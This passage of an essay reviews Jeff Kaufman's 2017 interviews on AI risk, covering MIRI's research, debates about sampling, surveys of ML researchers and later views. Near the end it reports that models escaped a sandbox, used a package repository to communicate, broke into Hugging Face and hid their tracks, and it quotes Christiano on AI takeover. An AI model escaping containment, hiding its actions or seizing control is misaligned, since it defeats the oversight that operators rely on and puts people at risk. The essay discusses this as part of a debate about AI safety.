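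Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He gave MIRI's programme about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced AI if it reached maturity and little other safety research took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent after accounting for other research, especially Christiano's idea of training systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of.

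Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, commented that the summary was decent but that he wanted to change the part about minor mistakes. He meant choices that seem small early in a design and later make a system extremely difficult to align with its operators' intentions. He compared these to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. Soares also wrote that he did not expect AGI code to need to be "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. Kaufman had thought that the demand for proof was the main difference between supporters of theory and supporters of Concrete Problems. Soares's comment suggests that Kaufman overstated the difference, at least for MIRI's leadership.

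A commenter in the same discussion raised Littman's complaint, saying that MIRI's programme had no way to get feedback from experiments and that they would pay more attention when a theory paper proposed an experiment that could disprove it. Someone replied that more feedback was possible than people assumed. AlphaGo already had to cope with uncertainty about the results of calculations too long to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty, so MIRI's theory might help explain how such systems fail. Showing this would have been a good answer to Littman, but it was only a suggestion.

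Dewey also counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about its programme. A commenter who had spent four years in ML objected that the field's reaction was weak evidence, because most people in it had never come across the work. Kaufman's interviews support that objection. But Dewey also had better evidence, because Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review MIRI papers. Their descriptions of the papers seemed mostly accurate to him. Some reviewers found parts of the work novel and impressive, but overall the reviews made the programme look less useful than other safety research.

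Dewey admitted that experts can overlook good work. He believed MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for that. He was less willing to explain AI researchers' response the same way, because he had no comparable evidence that the work in that case was good.

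Another commenter pointed out that all four technical advisers on the MIRI grant (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah) either had a background in ML or favoured an ML approach to safety. Kaufman thanked three of the four for their help with his own project, so the opinion he got from Dewey was not entirely independent. Someone else countered that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved towards ML over time.

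Dewey still wanted funders to support some of the research, because a 10 percent chance of being very useful is worth something and few others were doing it. Under the LessWrong link to his post, *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a commenter quoted the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who similarly argued that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, so its work helped to cover the range of reasonable possibilities. The dispute outlasted Kaufman's project. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still counted the programme among the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

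### The cryonics comparison

Dewey thought that most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety funding would come from field building, and that MIRI's research was much less useful for this because so few AI researchers liked it. In his 18 July update, Kaufman tentatively suggested that Dewey should go further, because a research programme that ML researchers disliked might put them off safety altogether.

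He took this worry from another Open Philanthropy report. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at how several young fields had developed. One was cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Its supporters had ended up with hostile relations with cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, as had advocates of molecular nanotechnology with chemists. Muehlhauser thought this hostility had plausibly stunted both young fields. It seemed to have arisen partly because their advocates appealed to the public before doing much scientific work and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields.

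In cryobiology the hostility became official. In *Cold War*, Darwin (1991) quoted a bylaw that let the governors of the cryobiologists' professional society refuse or expel members by a two-thirds vote. The grounds included promoting any practice that the governors considered incompatible with the society's scientific standards, or that misrepresented cryobiology. Mike Darwin, a prominent cryonicist, was not a neutral historian of the conflict, but the bylaw shows how severe it became.

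Kaufman thought superintelligence risk was "just on the edge" of becoming a field that nearby scientists oppose, and could go either way. Such a field, he wrote, loses the people who could do substantial technical work. He suspected that these scientists also avoid nearby topics. Both causes Muehlhauser identified were present to some degree. Bostrom's book and Elon Musk's public comments had reached a wide audience while the technical field was still small, and the 2003 essay had been rude about people with doctorates in AI.

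The comparison is less convincing in one respect, because safety already had supporters at leading ML labs, and even researchers who saw no long-term point in Concrete Problems thought it was good ML. Kaufman therefore wanted safety to develop mainly as a field within ML, where researchers could work on it without first accepting anything about superintelligence. Littman was already doing so with his research on how to specify what people care about.

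## The choice of interviewees and later judgements of the project

Kaufman has since reviewed the project in a post called "Reviewing my 2017 AI Risk Project", which his opening post of June 2017 now links to. He probably wrote the review recently, because in May 2026 it was missing from *Posts :: airisk*, his blog's list of posts on the subject, though he may not have tagged it. No copy of the review or of any comments on it has been found, so evidence of how his opinion changed has to come from other posts.

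The list has nothing between September 2017 and November 2024, but by 2026 he was much more worried. "Donating 80% While It Still Counts", a post collected in *Jeff Kaufman's Writing*, says that he and his wife, Julia, had given away half their income since 2014 and had drawn on savings to give 81 percent in 2025. They thought they were in "a critical window" for keeping very powerful AI from being disastrous. He now leads a team that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, partly because AI is becoming a substitute for expert biologists and so makes it easier to engineer a disease. That risk comes from people misusing AI, whereas his 2017 project was about loss of control.

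On 5 December 2026 he also wrote about loss of control, in *Why I'm Scared About AI* (2026), posted to LessWrong as jefftk. He argued that nobody should be confident that AI would go well. He compared the AI companies to people who have strapped everyone into a half-built aeroplane and are accelerating towards the rim of a canyon. They might finish the plane in time, but he wanted them to brake. One of his reasons was an incident from that summer, in which OpenAI models used a package repository, a site where programmers share code, as a message board. The models got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks. Their developers were not watching closely enough to notice.

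In 2017 Kaufman asked for a realistic example and found only invented ones, but this one happened. Nobody was hurt, and Kaufman said the actual impact was not what made it bad, so it is not an example of a catastrophe. But it is an answer to critics who ask "but why wouldn't you just" keep the system offline or watch what it does, two precautions they tend to suggest.

### Whom he heard and whom he published

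Kaufman asked readers whom he should talk to, and he also talked to friends. He did not try to draw a representative sample. No criticism of his choice of interviewees has turned up, nor has any later work that relies on the project, though there may be some of either on LessWrong or the EA Forum.

The fifteen people Kaufman thanked in September were weighted towards supporters of AI safety work. At least five of them (Amodei, Christiano, Dewey, Krakovna and Steinhardt) worked on AI safety or on funding it, while only Littman and Wiedenbeck had publicly told him that such work was premature. But the list is a poor guide to whom he interviewed, because he thanked these people for "their help", which could mean an interview, a reading suggestion or comments on a draft. Doubters may also have been more common among the "several others" who spoke to him anonymously.

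The four conversations he published lean the other way, since Amodei was worried and the other three people were not. In *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*, Kaufman described Wiedenbeck's views as "relatively similar" to those of Littman, another of the three. None of the four supported MIRI's programme, even though Kaufman had identified the demand for theory as one of the three main positions. His readers got the case for the programme mostly from Dewey, who stated it carefully but doubted it. A direct reply to Littman from a MIRI researcher could only have come in the comments.

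Littman was also an unusual sceptic because people had been asking him about AI risk for years. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, reported that the writer Ramez Naam had asked Littman and three other AI researchers to respond to warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Littman replied that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic.

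Littman had also answered a LessWrong questionnaire, *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. He gave a 1 percent chance that a human-level AI with a very fast internet connection would lead to superhuman intelligence within five years. He also described a graph he had once made of progress on 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The best known methods took time proportional to *c*ⁿ for a problem with *n* variables, and researchers kept finding methods with a smaller *c*. A straight line through their results took *c* below 1 in about 2050, at which point bigger problems would take less time than small ones. Littman meant the graph as a joke about extrapolation, and he made the same complaint seriously to Kaufman in 2017.

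Someone with this much practice is a good person to ask for the best sceptical argument, but a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher thinks. The same applies to Kaufman's interviews in general. If a well-informed person holds a view and can defend it, people who disagree should have an answer to it. But four conversations, or even twenty, with people found through friends and blog readers cannot show whether 5 percent of the field holds that view or 60 percent.

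The interviewees' right to withdraw may have skewed the published set further, but it is hard to say in which direction, because Kaufman did not reveal which side the one withdrawn conversation supported. The draft was accurate by then, so the interviewee presumably had some other reason to keep it private. A researcher in a sceptical department might not want colleagues to know about a fear of superintelligence, and one whose managers cared about safety might not want to call the subject a waste of time. The veto also gave interviewees some power over the wording. The published conversations come from people who were willing to be quoted, at least anonymously. The bluntest opinion in the project, that a crank had written Yudkowsky's 2003 essay, came from someone Kaufman did not name.

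### Two larger studies

Ten days after Kaufman's conclusion, Grace (2017) reported what a much larger group of ML researchers thought the worriers had got wrong. Katja Grace had surveyed them in 2016 and, according to her organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. She does not mention Kaufman, but she had much the same question about why people who build AI disagreed with people who feared it. She asked how far concerns about future risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. The first question was multiple choice and drew 118 answers. The second drew 74 free-text replies, which Grace sorted into groups.

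Most respondents thought the concerns came largely from misunderstandings. Grace believed that the first three groups of written replies expressed basically the same view. According to this view, current systems look impressive in a few examples, but those examples are much of what the systems can do. The systems need very well specified problems and often fail on slight variations. These respondents thought that nobody knows how to build general AI, and that even building a machine that could live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious.

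This is close to what Littman and Wiedenbeck told Kaufman, so on this point his small sample does not seem to have misled him. Grace gave the respondents' view of the technology some weight and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than she might have thought.

She also suspected that the respondents had partly misjudged the disagreement. She had the impression that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so when they meet someone who is worried, they conclude that this person expects dangerous AI soon. If she was right, that would help explain why technical distance accounted for less of the disagreement than Kaufman had hoped.

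One weakness of Grace's numbers is that the phrase "concerns about future risks from AI" is ambiguous. It could mean Stuart Russell's worry about badly specified objectives or, as Grace put it, reporters' worry about killer sex robots. A respondent who called the concerns a misunderstanding might have been thinking of either. Kaufman's conversations avoid this problem because he could ask people what they meant.

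A set of 97 interviews from February and March 2022 combined some of the advantages of both methods. The organisers picked 92 researchers from submissions to the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main ML conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewer noticed that those five had thought far more than most of the others about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. This is a good reason not to treat Kaufman's interviewees as typical, since he found many of them through personal contacts and recommendations.

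The 2022 group was also skewed, towards junior researchers. It included 38 PhD students and only three full professors, whereas both of Kaufman's named sceptics were professors.

Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point that AGI would happen. Among those, 32 percent gave a date within fifty years, 40 percent expected it in fifty to two hundred years, 18 percent expected it later still, and 28 percent gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. The professors' view that AGI was possible but far off was therefore still common five years later.

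About 22 percent of the 97 researchers thought AGI would never happen, and none of Kaufman's published conversations is built on that view. Chance could easily explain the gap. If a share *p* of researchers hold a view, the probability that *k* randomly chosen researchers all lack it is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With three interviews and a view held by 22 percent, that is 0.78³, or about 47 percent. With 97 interviews, even a view held by 3 percent of researchers would be missed only about 5 percent of the time. Kaufman did not choose people at random, and he heard from more people than he published, so this calculation does not describe his project exactly. But it shows that a handful of interviews can miss common arguments as well as fail to show how common they are.

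The 2022 interviewer also presented the researchers with the central argument for loss of control, that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both. A short summary of an interview, like the ones Kaufman wrote, can easily make someone's opinion look more settled than it is.

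Those who rejected the argument often expected the problem to be solved in the normal course of AI development, much as the unnamed industry researcher believed that neglected work would catch up. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, or expected testing to catch the failures before release. Littman and Wiedenbeck mostly doubted that anyone could do useful work yet, which is compatible with fully accepting the argument about the danger.

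Some of the researchers who were not interested in working on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the risk in current systems. Kaufman's friends had also wanted an example, but his readers had mostly offered them stories about future systems.

The large study is far from perfect. The interviewer skipped questions when a participant seemed unlikely to be interested, and one person sorted most of the answers, but nobody else fully checked the work. The interviews also affected the opinions they were meant to record. Five or six months later, 51 percent of the participants who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Kaufman did not publish such a follow-up, so nobody can tell whether his questions changed anyone's mind.

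### How much of an outsider he was

The project can fairly be called an outsider's investigation as far as the research goes, since Kaufman was a programmer, not an ML researcher. Before he started, MIRI's programme was the only technical approach to the problem he had seen set out, though he admitted that he had not been following closely.

Kaufman was not an outsider socially. He described himself as close to both groups, and several of the people who helped him, including Amodei and Dewey, had written work that he was trying to assess or rely on.

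Kaufman can be described as a well-connected amateur, whose connections probably got him conversations that a stranger would not have had. They also meant that much of his information about safety came from one fairly small circle, whose members read and reviewed each other's work. Even so, he ended up doubting a priority that many of them shared.

### The 2017 judgement and AI in late 2026

Kaufman judged in 2017 that AGI was still far off. He gave no date, so the forecast can't be marked simply right or wrong, but it looks less accurate now. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Nate Soares] and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name, recounts that AI agents were automating software tasks that take hours by 2025, and that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. These systems are large neural networks,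 built by extending and scaling the kind of technology that Littman and Wiedenbeck had expected AGI to leave behind. This does not prove that scaling alone will be enough to reach AGI, but it suggests that the technical distance was shorter than either professor believed. An argument Kaufman mentioned only briefly has held up better. He wrote that there might be little warning between systems that were clearly not very capable and systems that were extremely capable, so some people should always be working on making current ones safe.

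Littman has remained relaxed about the danger. In September 2025, shortly after Brown made him its first associate provost for AI, he appeared on a podcast that Amii presented as *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025). "Programs are not in charge, they're programs," he said. He described AI as a set of ideas, perhaps software, but not magic or an evil spirit. He was still working on ways for people to tell machines what they want. In 2017 his case had relied heavily on AGI being many breakthroughs away. The claim that people are in charge is different, because people could control very capable systems or fail to control fairly limited ones.

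The Hugging Face incident is a better test of that claim than any measure of AI capability. For a while, the people responsible did not know what their programs were doing. But temporarily losing track of a system is much less serious than being unable to stop it, and experts who have seen the same events still disagree about what to conclude from them. In October 2026, Jerry Kaplan discussed the incidents involving rogue agents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and still thought that those who feared the worst were mistaken.

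Christiano, whose comment Kaufman had used to explain the problem in 2017, told an audience in Toronto a month later that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quoted his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions humans make today. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

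The closer advanced AI is technically, the weaker Kaufman's 2017 case for leaving the research until later, even for someone whose estimate of the chance of disaster has not changed. He had also noticed that much of the work people recommended did not depend on a high estimate of the danger, only on one high enough to make prevention worth trying.

A commenter on the EA Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot*, who had once considered AI "a nothingburger", conceded that the safety community had been right about how fast AI would progress, and if anything too pessimistic about the pace. The commenter added that how much the community had done about the risk was "a different debate".
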